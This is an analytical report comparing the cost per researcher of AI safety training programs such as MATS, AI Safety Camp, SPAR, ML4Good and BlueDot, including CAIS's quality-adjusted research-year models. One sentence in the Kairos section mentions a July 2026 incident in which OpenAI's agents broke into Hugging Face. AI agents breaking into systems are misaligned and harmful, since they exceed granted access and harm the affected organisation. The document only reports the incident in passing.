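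Whether to count the extension as a training cost depends on its purpose. A fellow who spends nine months finishing a paper is already doing safety research, and $105,000 may be a reasonable price for that work and the computing it requires. Three-quarters of the participants in the 2024 extension published a paper, a blog post or code. A funder who would have paid for that research anyway should count only the main program as a training cost, at about $80,000 per placement. If the research is mainly practice, the full $185,000 is the better figure. The extension seems to provide both research and training, so the cost of training probably lies between the two figures.

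No data support the assumption that half would have come anyway. MATS has not published a comparison with rejected applicants, and its surveys record alumni's own judgments of how the program affected them.

### Selecting people who would have entered anyway

Some evidence suggests that many fellows would have entered the field without MATS. In the alumni impact analysis, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People this committed seem likely to have found another route into the field, so the placement rate may largely reflect whom MATS admits.

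Fellows who would have taken part unpaid may still have needed the program, though, because it gave them a mentor, an office and introductions to employers, all of which may be hard to get elsewhere. Their answer is better evidence about the stipend, which made no difference to whether they took part. Even if all 30% would have entered the field without MATS and everyone else needed it, the cost per researcher added to the field would rise only from $43,750 to $62,500 at 2024 prices. If half of the others would also have entered anyway, it would be $125,000.

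Kidd said when commenting on AI Safety Camp that MATS exists mainly to speed up people's progress, not to be the only reason they are hired, so it picks the strongest applicants. He argues that these people would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at an established safety organisation.

His argument is persuasive about a fellow's options on the day the program starts, since most people with a permanent job offer in the field would probably take it. But someone without an offer in June may get one in September, or only after two more years of trying, and the value of MATS depends on which is more likely. In the alumni analysis, 10% of respondents said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These figures give only a little information about when fellows would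 otherwise have found jobs, because someone can publish a paper earlier without getting a job any sooner.

Individual cases suggest that the gain can be large. Jesse Hoogland, an alumnus who runs the research group Timaeus, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but that the program brought it forward by more than a year. Kidd chose this example to make his case, so it is not evidence of the typical gain.

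### What an earlier year costs

If MATS only brings each placed fellow into the field a year early, each placement adds one year of work. That year costs $43,750 at 2024 prices, or $185,000 at 2026 prices with the extension. The cost per added year is much lower if some fellows would otherwise never have entered the field. The table compares pure acceleration with two mixed cases, in which half of the placed fellows arrive a year early and the other half would never have entered without MATS.

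| What the program achieves | At $35,000 per fellow | At $60,000 per fellow | At $139,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrive one year early | $44,000 | $80,000 | $185,000 |
| Half arrive one year early, half are new and add 3 years each | $22,000 | $40,000 | $93,000 |
| Half arrive one year early, half are new and add 10 years each | $8,000 | $15,000 | $34,000 |

*Program cost per added year of work, using an 80% placement rate in the first column of figures and 75% in the others.*

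In the first column, an added year costs more than five times as much under pure acceleration as with ten-year careers. If only the next three years matter, the ratio falls to two. Kidd thinks AI may match human abilities in general within a few years, so the distinction between an accelerated fellow and a new one matters much less to him than it would to someone planning for decades.

The cost also depends on how much time a fellow gains. If the average is six months instead of a year, every figure in the first row doubles. A fellow spends three months in the main program and perhaps nine more in the extension. If that research counts towards the year gained, the work after MATS can't also count as a full extra year.

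As with AI Safety Camp, the comparison changes if the same funder also pays the researcher's salary. At the $80,000 salary Holton and Yagudin used, a year gained through the main program at 2026 prices costs $160,000 including salary, twice as much as a year from someone already trained. For such a funder, paying to speed up a researcher's entry makes sense only if trained researchers are hard to find or MATS fellows are considerably better than the trained researchers available.

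A shortage of jobs would weaken the case further. In its account of the 2024 extension, MATS attributed some of its graduates' unemployment to there being fewer safety positions than people who wanted them. If the number of positions is fixed, a fellow who takes one a year early may only displace another candidate for that year. Funding has grown a lot since 2024, so the shortage may be less severe now, but nobody seems to have measured it.

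MATS could measure how much time its fellows gain by comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. It already scores applicants, so it could check how long people just above and below the cutoff took to find their first job in the field. Kidd has objected to a more rigorous test, which would choose among the best applicants by lottery. He says that mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers too long to wait. Comparing past applicants would require no lottery and could use cohorts whose results are already in. It would reveal little about the strongest fellows, who may account for most of the program's value, but it would show how much MATS helps people near the cutoff, the people a larger grant would let in.

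## Mentor hours per researcher

The dollar costs for MATS leave out mentors' time because the mentors volunteer. Kidd calls them the program's main client, ahead of the fellows. The field still loses whatever the mentors would otherwise have done with that time. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its mentors what they would give up to take on one more fellow, and 95% said time on their own projects, while 20% said time with their other fellows. Some said that without MATS they would have mentored for another program, in which case the loss falls mostly on that program's participants.

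### Hours per placement

Fellows in the same cohort estimated how many hours a week their mentor spent communicating with them. The median was two and the average was three. Over the ten-week program, the average comes to 30 hours per fellow, or 1,890 hours for all 63 fellows, which is nearly one person's working year. With roughly 20 mentors, that is about nine hours a week each. The 1,890-hour total may be too high, since a one-hour meeting with four fellows would count as four hours. It also omits any time mentors spent reading drafts or thinking about a project alone.

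The program now lasts 12 weeks. Most streams that give a figure in MATS's *Summer 2026* offer about an hour a week, the minimum MATS sets. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a theory group in Berkeley, often get two or three. The main program therefore takes 12 to 36 mentor hours per fellow. The upper figure assumes the 2023–24 average still holds.

The extension adds more mentor hours, but MATS doesn't publish how many. It accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program, according to MATS (2026), though mentors are less involved by then. If the three-quarters of fellows who continue get one hour a week with a mentor for nine months, the extension adds 29 hours per fellow, averaged over all fellows.

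SPAR asks each mentor for 2 to 10 hours a week over three months. For an earlier round, SPAR (2025) put the upper end at 15 hours, depending partly on how many mentees a mentor took. According to a Kairos job advertisement, each cohort has more than 400 mentees and 130 mentors, or about three mentees per mentor. If a mentor spent six hours a week for 13 weeks, that would come to about 25 hours per mentee. The range of 2 to 10 hours a week gives 8 to 42 hours per mentee.

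AI Safety Camp required project leads in its 2026 edition to put in at least 10 hours a week for three months, or at least 130 hours per project. With five team members, that is at least 26 hours of the lead's time per member.

| Program | Mentor or lead hours per participant | Placement rate | Hours per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS main program, one hour a week | 12 | 75% | 16 |
| MATS main program, three hours a week | 36 | 75% | 48 |
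| MATS main program and extension | 65 | 75% | 87 |
| SPAR, six hours a week per mentor | 25 | 25–50% (assumed) | 51–101 |
| AI Safety Camp | 26 | 21% | 125 |

*The camp's placement rate comes from Arb's tracking of camps 4 to 6, which used an older format.*

SPAR would have to place just over half of its mentees to match the 48 hours in the second row. If its mentors give only the minimum of two hours a week, 18% would be enough.

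The table leaves out the time mentors spend choosing participants. MATS had 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, and most mentors set their own questions or tasks. If each application took half an hour of a mentor's time, selection would add about three and a half hours per fellow. Some mentors spend far longer. Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally, took 30 applicants through a month-long remote course before choosing 10 of them.

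### The price of an hour

One way to price mentoring is by salary. At $150 an hour, the 48 hours of mentoring per MATS placement cost $7,200, and at $500 an hour they cost $24,000. The main program costs about $80,000 per placement in 2026, so mentoring adds 9% to 30% to that cost.

Mentors seem to value their time more highly than fellows do. MATS asked both groups how large a grant they would have accepted in place of research managers' help, and how many productive hours that help had given them. The answers worked out at an average of $690 an hour for mentors who gained time and $160 an hour for fellows. The $690 is probably too high as a price for time alone, because some mentors valued the help without gaining any hours from it. About 15 mentors answered the grant question.

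The other way is to estimate the cost of replacing the research a mentor gives up. Holton and Yagudin's figure of $80,000 a year for an existing researcher comes to about $40 an hour. A mentor's hour is worth $400 if it produces as much research as ten of those hours, and $2,000 if it produces as much as fifty. Both ratios are hypothetical, and nobody has a good way to measure them.

| Basis for the price | Price of an hour | Added cost per MATS placement | Increase on $80,000 |
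|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of $300,000 | $150 | $7,200 | 9% |
| Salary of $1 million | $500 | $24,000 | 30% |
| Mentors' own valuation | $690 | $33,000 | 41% |
| Research forgone, 10 times an ordinary researcher's | $400 | $19,000 | 24% |
| Research forgone, 50 times an ordinary researcher's | $2,000 | $96,000 | 120% |

Whichever salary is used to value mentors' time, mentoring is a minor part of what MATS costs. It becomes the largest part only if mentors are many times more productive than the researchers a funder could otherwise pay. Some people in the field believe its best researchers are that productive.

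Unpaid time matters much more for a cheap program. At a conversion rate of 5–10%, AI Safety Camp uses 260 to 520 lead hours for each new researcher. Even at $40 an hour, that adds $10,000 to $21,000 to a headline cost of $12,000 to $30,000. But this overstates the cost of supervision, because the camp expects its leads to work on the project themselves, and many of their hours go into research they wanted to do anyway.

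### What mentors get in return

Mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS program rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The benefits they mentioned most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects.

The first and third of these shouldn't be subtracted from the cost of mentors' time. They are the program's intended effect, which the number of placements is already meant to capture, so subtracting them would count them twice. Research output, hiring and practice in supervising can offset the cost, because the mentor would value them even if the fellow later left the field.

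Research output could easily justify a mentor's time. A mentor who spends 30 hours on a fellow over ten weeks gets 400 hours of the fellow's work. If that work advances the mentor's own agenda, each hour of it need only be worth 7.5% of an hour of the mentor's time. But far fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this to the shortness of the program and the high expectations of first-time mentors, who made up 16 of the 23 it listed. One mentor thought the research mattered less than the practice in mentoring, but others disagreed. One said that an interpretability benchmark was getting done that otherwise wouldn't have been, and another credited an earlier cohort with a whole line of work on steering vectors, a technique for changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity.

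There is less evidence on hiring. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, said that an earlier cohort had led to a researcher being hired to work on her agenda. SPAR tells prospective mentors that many past mentors invited mentees back for further projects or hired them. It also lets mentors reject every applicant if none suits them, so a mentor who sees nothing to gain can withdraw before spending much time.

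Practice in supervising may be the most valuable of the three if the field mainly lacks supervisors. Mentors estimated that MATS had improved their mentoring ability by 18% on average. One said it had put them three to six months ahead, and that they would now take two or three interns the following summer instead of one or two. These are self-reports from a small group, and an 18% improvement in mentoring ability has no clear meaning. The extra intern is more informative because, if the mentor is right, their time at MATS created another supervised place within a few months.

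Mentors whose fellows work directly on their agenda probably benefit enough to make up for a good part of the time they spend. There is too little evidence to say whether other mentors do. They volunteered, which shows they thought mentoring was worthwhile, but many did so to help the field and may not have gained enough research to make up for their time.

### Too few people to supervise

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people the field needs. They said the field has plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work with little supervision from the start, and turn away promising candidates who can't. A few large organisations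 had enough supervisors but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

The interviews were mostly about technical research, and MATS presents the results as impressions, without counts. MATS chose the organisations and has an interest in the conclusion that mentoring is scarce. Still, hiring managers outside MATS have no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it is to supervise juniors.

The mentor shortage has not always been the main constraint on MATS. In winter 2023–24, it lacked the money to give most mentors as many fellows as they wanted. It had about three fellows per mentor then, compared with 1.2 in summer 2026 (120 fellows and 100 mentors). The newer ratio is hard to interpret because some streams assign several mentors to a project, but it doesn't suggest that MATS has run out of willing mentors. Kidd claims only that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Nanda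 alone has worked with about 60 fellows.

Supervision continues after the program. If a newly hired junior researcher needs two hours a week from a senior colleague, that comes to about 100 hours in the first year, about twice the 48 mentor hours MATS needed to place them. A program that saves mentor time by sending out less independent researchers may shift that supervision to their employers.

### Dollars or hours

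Funders should compare programs by cost per researcher when money is scarce, and by how much research each mentor hour eventually produces when mentors are scarce. The two measures can rank programs in opposite orders.

AI Safety Camp spends about $38,000 and 330 lead hours on each new researcher, assuming the 7.9% conversion rate Arb measured and the larger of the two budgets. The MATS main program spends about $160,000 and 96 mentor hours on each counterfactual placement, if half of its placed fellows would have entered the field anyway. The camp therefore spends about a quarter as much money per researcher but uses more than three times as many hours. If lead hours and mentor hours are valued at the same rate, the total cost per researcher is equal at about $520 an hour, and MATS costs less at any higher rate.

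But the hours do not all cost the same. People can lead a camp project after a year of a PhD or a program such as MATS. SPAR looks for mentors about as experienced as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and doesn't require them to have mentored before. MATS mentors come from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. If a camp lead's hour is worth $40 and a MATS mentor's is worth $500, the camp's total is $51,000, still much lower than the $208,000 for MATS.

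The camp therefore uses many hours but few from senior researchers, whose time is in short supply. That advantage shrinks when its graduates go on to MATS or to a first job, where senior researchers have to finish training them. A fair ranking would require following people until they could work independently, counting every senior hour along the way, and crediting programs for graduates who become supervisors. No program publishes this kind of data.

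Interviewees proposed that each mentor write a standard evaluation of the candidate. Employers give the most weight to the opinion of a trusted researcher who has worked with the candidate, so this would help them and take mentors little extra time. Some interviewees suggested four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. At three hours a week, a trial would take 12 mentor hours per candidate instead of 36. Others wanted longer assessments, because three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work without close supervision.

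### Research managers and AI tools

MATS introduced support staff partly because mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of a fellow's research. Besides helping fellows, research managers now report on progress and warn mentors about problems. Mentors in winter 2023–24 reported that this help gained them an average of 8.9 productive hours over ten weeks, with a median of four. The average gain is about a tenth of the roughly 90 hours each mentor gave in total.

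Research managers seem to add to mentoring more than they replace it. All mentors thought they could have provided some of the same help, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. Fellows gained more, an average of 21 productive hours. MATS found that research managers were more useful during the 2024 extension, when mentors stepped back, than in the main program. They may therefore be most valuable for keeping a project going once a mentor has set its direction. They can't fully replace a senior researcher, and 40% of mentors who had a research manager suggested that these managers would benefit from more research experience.

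Automated screening also saves mentors time. MATS planned to give more applicants a coding test after winter 2023–24 so that mentors would read fewer applications. The screening for summer 2026 removed about 1,600 applicants before mentors ranked the rest. At ten minutes each, reading those applications would have taken mentors about 270 hours, or a little over two hours for each fellow admitted.

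There is less reason to expect AI to reduce the supervision that juniors need. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept it uncritically, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected that they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, which would reduce the total demand for supervision but not necessarily the hours each junior takes. If AI lets senior researchers get more done in an hour, they will also give up more research for each hour they spend mentoring.

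## ML4Good, Kairos and BlueDot: cost per outcome in short and remote programs

MATS fellows and AI Safety Camp teams spend months on a research project, but many newcomers start with something shorter or less demanding. ML4Good runs eight-day bootcamps, Kairos runs SPAR's remote mentoring and supports university groups, and BlueDot Impact teaches online courses. These programs are meant to reach many people at a low cost per person, so their value for money depends on how many participants end up working in the field.

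### ML4Good: about €1,500 per participant

ML4Good's founder tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and concluded that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. Its bootcamps are now residential and free, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy, according to ML4Good (2026). Each typically attracts 130 to 150 applications. Staff interview about 40 people for 15 minutes each and admit around 20, or one in seven applicants.

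In 2026, after an audit criticised the evidence that AI safety training programs publish, ML4Good released an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. In a comment, its staff say the assessment includes a fully loaded cost per outcome, the alumni survey's response rate, an extrapolation to people who didn't respond, and caveats about method. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni. The staff don't give the cost or define an outcome in the comment, but ML4Good's running costs allow a rough estimate.

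The extrapolation matters because, as with the MATS surveys, successful alumni are more likely to answer. Suppose half of a program's alumni respond and 40% of them have jobs in the field. If non-respondents found such jobs half as often, the true rate is 30%. Choosing the measures before seeing the answers also stops a program from picking the most flattering definition. However, ML4Good chose its measures after the bootcamps, when staff may already have known how some alumni were doing. It has not compared participants with rejected applicants, though it aims to do so for its next cohort.

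An average ML4Good bootcamp costs about €30,000, mostly for staff, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. At about 12 bootcamps a year, ML4Good would spend €360,000 on 240 people. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives a similar figure of 250 students a year. ML4Good also has two full-time staff. If the €30,000 excludes their salaries, and we assume each costs €60,000 a year, the cost per participant rises to €2,000.

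Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504, or about $140,000, for bootcamps. At the average cost, that would pay for four or five bootcamps, with about 90 participants in total. The same money would pay for two fellows in the main MATS program at 2026 prices.

If one person in each bootcamp enters the field because of it, the cost per entrant is €30,000. If three do, it is €10,000. A commenter who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programs wrote that the bootcamps are mostly run for the three best participants, who often have more impact than all the others combined. But the best participants are likely to have had other ways into the field. If only one of the three needed the bootcamp, the cost per entrant is again €30,000.

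These figures leave out participants' time. Twenty people working eight hours a day for eight days put in 1,280 hours. Valued at €10 an hour, that time would add €12,800 to the cost of each bootcamp.

### Kairos: 80 placements at an unknown cost

Kairos started in mid-2024 with Pathfinder, a program that funds university AI safety groups and pairs their organisers with mentors, and later took over SPAR. In January 2026 it still had only three staff, so its strategy was to run programs that could take on more people at little extra cost. Pathfinder grew from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. SPAR is now five times as large as when Kairos took it over, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 mentees in the current round.

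Applications to SPAR have grown even faster, from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. With 500 places, SPAR would accept about one applicant in twelve, compared with roughly one in six when it had 2,400 applications and 400 places. Kairos says many of the additional applications are weak, though the number of strong ones has also risen.

In what it calls a shallow retrospective, Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after attending its programs. An AI agent searched for past participants who now worked in the field. Staff then checked each result and kept only people at organisations that met their standard for commitment to AI safety or policy. Kairos calls the count conservative. The manual check could not recover anyone the agent had missed, and the count leaves out independent researchers, whom other programs may include.

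Kairos doesn't say how many participants it looked up. SPAR had about 100 mentees when Kairos took over and more than 400 in a recent round. If three or four rounds had finished, averaging 250 mentees each, 750 to 1,000 people would have taken part. Eighty placements would then be 8% to 11% of SPAR's mentees, and a smaller share once Pathfinder's organisers are added. Many participants had had little time to find a job, but these rates are still well below the 25–50% assumed for SPAR in the comparison of mentor hours. At 10%, SPAR would use about 250 mentor hours per placement.

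Kairos attributes a large fraction of the 80 placements mainly to its own work. It points out that it reaches people early, that many of the 80 had attended no other organisation's programs, and that it surveys participants before and after each program. The second point is good evidence that no other program deserves the credit for those people, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed out of the field without Kairos. Someone who had never heard of SPAR could have taken a BlueDot course instead. The surveys have a similar weakness, because people's plans can change during a program for reasons unrelated to it.

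Recent news is one such reason. Kairos says many applicants trace their interest to events such as the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These applicants might well look for another way into AI safety if SPAR turned them away.

Kairos has not said what it spent to produce the 80 placements. Its staff of three suggests that the amount was modest. But Pathfinder also gives money to student groups, and SPAR pays for some computing, so salaries alone would be a poor estimate of the total.

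A count of placements also leaves out participants who go on to make AI more capable instead of safer. In the comments on Kairos's announcement, one reader asked how Kairos would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. A university group organiser answered that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, because safety is more neglected. The reader then asked whether training equal numbers of each would speed progress up or slow it down if the current pace requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. In a ten-person field with that ratio, adding one of each would double the number of safety researchers and increase the number of capabilities researchers by 11%. Whether that helps depends on how much of the safety work reduces risk and how much of it lets companies move faster.

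### How quickly participants start contributing

Kairos now thinks its most promising participants take about 5 to 9 months to start having an impact, down from the 1 to 3 years it expected when it was founded. The new estimate covers roughly the top 10% of SPAR mentees and the top 30% of Pathfinder organisers.

How soon participants start contributing could make a large difference to the program's value. If only the next three years matter, someone who starts after two years adds one year of work, while someone who starts after seven months adds about 2.4 years. The same spending would produce more than twice as much work with the earlier start.

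However, the estimate probably understates how long people take to find a job. A participant from a recent round who will take two years doesn't have a job yet, so Kairos can only observe those who found one quickly. Following a single round for three years would avoid this problem. Kairos also thinks people are moving faster mainly because they feel more urgency, with some dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. If so, people who enter the field without Kairos are probably moving faster too, and Kairos can't take credit for the whole gain.

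### Why $50 million divided by 80 is the wrong cost

In 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $50 million to Kairos for two years. The money will pay for future participants, and nobody yet knows how many of them will find jobs in the field. Dividing it by the 80 people already placed gives $625,000 each, but this is not the cost per placement, because other money paid for the programs those people attended.

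Much of it will also go to work that doesn't produce placements directly. Kairos is launching an incubator for new organisations, a team for short-term projects with "a large initial budget", and a database where programs and employers can share information about candidates. If the incubator starts a useful organisation, or the database helps MATS find a better fellow, the benefit might not show up in a count of Kairos's own alumni. One commenter worried that Kairos was taking on too many new directions and overestimating how clear the success criteria were in each.

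Kairos no longer wants to minimize SPAR's variable costs, such as computing, and it plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors. It now has 12 staff and hopes to have 18 by the end of 2026. Even 24 staff at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year, less than a quarter of the annual $25 million, so most of the money must be for something other than salaries.

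A fairer test is how many placements Kairos would need over the next two years to match MATS on cost per placement. It would need 625 at the $80,000 estimated for the main MATS program, or 270 at the $185,000 that includes the MATS extension.

At roughly their current size, Kairos's programs would offer about 3,100 places over two years, assuming four SPAR rounds of 500 mentees, four semesters of Pathfinder with 100 organisers each, and 24 workshops for 30 people. If 8% to 11% of those places led to a placement, Kairos would produce about 250 to 340 placements at $147,000 to $200,000 each. This estimate overstates the cost of each placement because it includes all spending on the incubator and special projects, and it ignores Kairos's planned growth. It still suggests that Kairos may not remain a cheap source of placements now that its budget is much larger.

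### BlueDot: 25% of an unknown number

BlueDot Impact has raised about $35 million. It claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it calculated the percentage. Working out a cost per role from this claim would require the number of graduates and the amount BlueDot spent on them. It would also require the number who started a course, because BlueDot pays for those who drop out too.

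The choice of denominator could change the cost per role severalfold. In a hypothetical course, 1,000 people start, 700 finish and 300 of those answer a survey. If 75 report an impactful role, the program can say that 25% of graduates who responded found one. At £440 per student, applying that 25% to everyone who started would give £1,760 per role, while counting only the 75 known cases would give about £5,900.

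The definition of an impactful role matters just as much, because the role might be outside AI safety or might be an internship. If the claimed 25% of graduates do move into impactful roles, BlueDot could spend $20,000 on each graduate and still match the main MATS program's $80,000 per placement. At $20,000 each, the entire $35 million would cover only 1,750 graduates. The comparison with MATS is fair only if BlueDot's impactful roles are as closely tied to AI safety as the jobs MATS counts.

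Better information is available about the students who took BlueDot's 2022 alignment course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications, 342 offers and a cost of roughly £440 per student. That comes to about £150,000 in total. BlueDot offered places to 76% of applicants, so selection explains much less of its students' later careers than it does for MATS fellows.

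BlueDot estimated from application forms that 18 of the 342 students, or 5%, were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. It later searched the students' LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. This approach doesn't depend on who answers a survey, and it lets BlueDot subtract people who were already in the field.

BlueDot judged students' starting point from what they wrote on a form and their later position from what they had put online, so some people may appear to have changed careers only because the two sources differ. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't separate the course's effect from everything else that happened in between. Interest in AI grew greatly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and some of these students would have moved into AI safety without any course.

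The table applies several possible success rates to the 2022 cohort. The first is BlueDot's later 25% claim, and the second subtracts the 5% who were already in the field. The third counts only half of the remainder, on the assumption that the other half would have entered the field anyway.

| Share of students counted as successes | Students | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 86 | £1,760 |
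| 20% | about 68 | £2,200 |
| 10% | about 34 | £4,400 |
| 1% | 3 or 4 | £44,000 |

*Hypothetical success rates applied to 342 students at £440 each.*

Even the cost in the last row is well below the estimated $160,000 per counterfactual placement for the main MATS program. An online course can therefore look cheap even if it changes the careers of only 1% of its students.

### When a lower cost per participant helps

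A program that costs a tenth as much per person as another has a lower cost per placement only if its conversion rate is more than a tenth of the other's. The next table shows the share of participants who would have to become counterfactual placements for each program to match the $160,000 per placement for MATS.

| Program | Cost per participant | Conversion rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| MATS main program, 2026 | $60,000 | 37.5% |
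| AI Safety Camp, with stipends | $3,000 | 1.9% |
| ML4Good | €1,500 (about $1,700) | 1.1% |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | £440 (about $550) | 0.3% |

ML4Good would need one such person from about every five bootcamps, and BlueDot would have needed one from its whole 2022 cohort. On cash costs alone, cheap programs have a very large advantage and could plausibly clear these thresholds.

It is much harder to prove that a program has met such a low threshold. In a cohort of 342, the difference between one person and none is far too small for a survey or an internet search to detect reliably. If BlueDot misjudged the starting point of two students, the error would exceed the effect it needed to find. Such a program could be excellent value or have no effect, and its published results might look the same either way.

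As with AI Safety Camp, the cost of a short program is only part of the cost of training a researcher. Suppose a course spends $550 per student and leads 2% of its students to become MATS fellows who otherwise would not have. The course has then spent $27,500 per new fellow. If 75% of fellows go on to a job in the field, the course's own cost is about $37,000 per placement. MATS spends another $80,000 per placement on the same people, for a total of about $117,000. If MATS has a fixed number of places, each new fellow also displaces another applicant.

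ML4Good and Kairos both think meeting in person raises conversion. An ML4Good bootcamp costs about three times as much per person as BlueDot's 2022 course, so it must convert more than three times the share of participants to be cheaper per placement. ML4Good's founder prefers bootcamps to online courses, which implies that it does. Kairos, which now also runs short workshops, says they seem to be the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to move into full-time work. Some of the credit for those moves belongs to whoever introduced these people to the subject. Both organisations run the kind of event they recommend, and ML4Good has yet to compare its participants with similar people who didn't attend.

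The same rule applies when a program expands. The table shows a hypothetical remote program with fixed costs of $500,000 plus $500 per participant. As the program grows, it has to admit weaker applicants.

| Participants | Cost per participant | Conversion rate | Placements | Average cost per placement | Cost per additional placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $3,000 | 15% | 30 | $20,000 | – |
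| 500 | $1,500 | 10% | 50 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 6% | 60 | $16,700 | $25,000 |

Growing from 200 to 500 participants is a good investment because the cost per participant halves while the conversion rate falls by only a third. In the next expansion, the cost per participant falls by a third but the conversion rate falls by 40%. The average cost per placement rises only slightly, but the last ten placements cost $25,000 each. A funder who saw only the cost per participant would think the program was still becoming more efficient.

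SPAR may be in a better position than this invented program, because its applications have grown faster than its places. It could double to 1,000 mentees and still accept only one applicant in six, about the same proportion as before the recent surge. Whether conversion would fall depends on how many of the 6,000 applicants are strong.

ML4Good limits this problem by setting a standard first and then sizing the cohort to the number of people who meet it. At a fixed €30,000, a bootcamp would cost €2,000 per participant if 15 people pass and €1,200 if 25 do, although extra beds and meals would reduce the saving. Since the additional participants meet the same standard, there is less reason to expect a lower conversion rate.

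## The Center for AI Safety's models: research years per million dollars

The estimates for camps, fellowships and courses count people, regardless of what research they go on to do. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does safety research and runs field-building programs, commissioned models that count the research itself. The modellers published two analyses that year, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. CAIS did not fully endorse the numbers, and the modellers meant them to inform its strategy, not dictate it.

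The models' unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). Because it weights each person's research by quality, it addresses Thomas Kwa's objection to AI Safety Camp's head count. It also counts the benefit of programs that create no new researchers. For example, most guests at a machine-learning conference already do research, but a social event there can add QARYs by moving some of their work towards safety. The modellers chose this unit over estimates of how far each program reduces the risk of catastrophe because they thought such estimates would require much stronger assumptions.

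The unit covers technical research only. A graduate who goes to work for a legislator adds nothing to a program's score.

### How the calculation works

A QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done today, by a research scientist at peak productivity whose ability is average for the machine-learning community. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). CAIS weights all other research to convert it into QARYs. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a research scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time counts as a tenth of an hour. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Topics that CAIS considers of limited relevance to safety can count as zero.

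In plain notation, a participant's research comes to:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × (total over 60 years of: research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of still working in AI)

Scientist-equivalence is the weight for the person's role. The modellers calculate this figure twice, once with the program and once without it. Then:

benefit = participants × (QARYs per participant with the program − QARYs per participant without it)

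cost-effectiveness = benefit / cost in millions of dollars

The equation subtracts the research that would have happened anyway, which serves the same purpose as the counterfactual share in a cost per placement. It does not account for replacement, so a student who wins a PhD place counts in full even if an equally good applicant misses out as a result.

The student analysis illustrates its method with a hypothetical program that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each graduates in two years, has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work for 58 years. They would work on adversarial robustness with the program and on something irrelevant to safety without it. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten together add 11.6 QARYs for $0.2 million, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

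For the actual programs, the modellers replace the flat 2% with a series of estimates of how likely students are to pursue safety research seriously, enter a leading PhD program, and find a post at a strong research institution with or without a PhD. They value a PhD student at 0.1 scientists during the degree and an average of 0.67 afterwards. A small minority may account for much of that 0.67. If one graduate in twenty became a professor, those professors alone would contribute 0.5.

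The models also discount future research, so that work done a year from now counts 20% less than work done today. The calculation for the invented program ignores this discount. Applying it would reduce each 58-year career to the equivalent of 2.9 years, and the result would fall from 58 QARYs per $1 million to 2.9.

### Results for seven programs

The student analysis covers four programs. The Atlas Fellowship gave high school students a scholarship and ten days of teaching, mostly on rationality. MLSS was a summer course in machine-learning safety that CAIS ran for undergraduates and later discontinued. The third program, a student group, is a composite of expensive, high-engagement groups at top universities. The fourth gave stipends to undergraduates who had found an opportunity to do safety research.

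The three professional programs are the Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize competition) and a social and a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The modellers compared all seven programs with two baselines, in which a funder pays either a scientist for one year or a PhD student for five years to work on trojans.

| Program | QARYs per $1 million | QARYs added | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
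| NeurIPS social | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Baseline: scientist for one year | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| Baseline: PhD student for five years | 35 | 8.7 | $250,000 |
| MLSS | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9,000,000 |

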